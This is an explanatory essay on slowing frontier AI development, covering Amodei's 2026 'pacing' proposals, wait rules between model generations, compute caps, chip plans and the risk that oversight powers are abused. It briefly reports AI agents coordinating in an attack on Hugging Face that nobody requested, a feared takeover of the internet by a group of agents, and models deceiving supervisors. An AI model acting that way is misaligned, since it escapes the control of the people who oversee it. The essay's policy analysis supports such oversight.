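Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 10 years and the protection against it in 15, and each unprotected year carries a 2% risk of disaster. The total risk over those five years is nearly 10%. Developing the protection three years sooner, or the dangerous technology three years later, would reduce the risk to about 4%.

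Promising ways to prevent collapse without depending on superintelligence include testing sewage for new diseases and installing ventilation that removes any airborne germ, natural or engineered. Having vaccine factories and trial plans ready in advance could save more time than designing vaccines faster. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but trials and approval took most of 2020.

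Some protective technologies are dangerous themselves. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it, and scientists who collect dangerous viruses to make vaccines may let one escape. Companies also earn little from preventing disasters, so governments would have to pay for much of this work.

Limited AI tools can help with well-defined problems. Such a tool does one job, takes no action by itself, and produces results that people can check. For example, anyone can compare an AI weather forecast with the next day's weather. But even a limited tool can do harm. In 2022, researchers reported that a drug-design program had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours after they told it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it.

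In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or misuse. How well it works as a defence may depend on who gets it first and how fast they can act. For example, if a power company gets a tool four weeks before attackers do, and the tool finds 100 flaws in the company's software, engineers who can repair five a week will still have 80 left to fix when the attackers get it.

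### Slowing frontier AI

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears.

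Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, joined the call in September. AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could work together on something nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable group might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when AI was too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from it, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments.

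Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump refused, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let the evaluators in but not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

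On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
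- Evaluators inside each company have roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model has to wait before it helps to improve later ones.
- The law limits how fast AI advances across the industry.

Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on new models, and it has delayed training its next one from November to January. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model has to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day rule allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day rule allows at most four. Neither rule limits how much better each generation can be. If automation cut the time to build a generation from six months to two, a 90-day wait would raise it to only five, so progress would still be faster than before. This supports safety researcher Andrew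 Yoon's objection that AI could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI, likes many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei by permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

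OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which people could relax as safety improves. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would give companies a common scale, but two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in their ability to hack a computer or deceive a supervisor.

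Other proposals limit computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, with auditors checking how they use their computers. In the paper's example, that share is 64% before the cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, by about a year. This is plausible, because if computing power quadruples every year, a cut from 64% to 15% removes slightly more than a year's growth. But they think a year is probably not enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on more durable measures.

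Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan for a pause of perhaps ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. People could keep using AI, but governments would still have to deal with the training chips that companies already own.

Whether the United States would lose its AI lead by slowing down depends on how much China learns from American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates weaken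 the objection that a short slowdown would let China catch up, but they do little to answer that objection for a ten-year pause.

By the end of November, neither government had agreed to slow AI. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, expects a presidential veto. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to enforce it. Some proposals are specific, but they differ on whether to limit waiting times, abilities, computing power or chips.

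### Powers that could be abused

The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger warns that preventing a catastrophe can lead to tyranny. According to Benjamin Life's summary in the P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, new technology pushes society towards either spreading breakdown or total surveillance and control, and fleeing one drives people towards the other. For example, if anyone could make a plague at home, a government might want to watch every home. Schmachtenberger hopes for a third outcome, in which many people share power and society grows stronger from its shocks. This goal is attractive, but it leaves open whom a government should watch.

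The proposals differ greatly in how much power they require:

| Measure | Power that someone could abuse | Benefit if nobody builds powerful AI | Benefit if someone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient food and local backups | Rationing in an emergency | More people survive a disaster | People can manage if AI fails or they have to switch it off |
| Lower resource use | Taxes and quotas | Slower depletion and less pollution | Room for some of AI's demand for energy |
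| Citizens' assemblies | Choosing the experts and the questions | Rulers hear about problems sooner | The public has a say over AI |
| A limit on wealth | Tracking and seizing property | Less domination by the rich | Less power for the owners of AI companies |
| Disease detection and secure software | Monitoring people's health and computers | Fewer epidemics and cyberattacks | Protection against people who misuse AI |
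| Slower frontier AI | Deciding who may train or use AI | None, unless it is the reason nobody builds it | More time to make AI safe |

Food research, seed vaults and local power supplies are the easiest to support, because they need little new authority and help in both cases. Slowing AI needs much more authority. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could block a model. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Courts, published reasons and laws that expire unless legislators renew them would help too. The chip plan raises the same problem, because its chips could be set to run only approved models, and whoever approved the models would decide which AI everyone else could use.

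Regulators could currently slow frontier AI without monitoring ordinary people, because only a few companies have enough chips to train the best models. That may change as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. A permanent ban would then require governments to monitor many more companies and universities than a slowdown of a year or two would.
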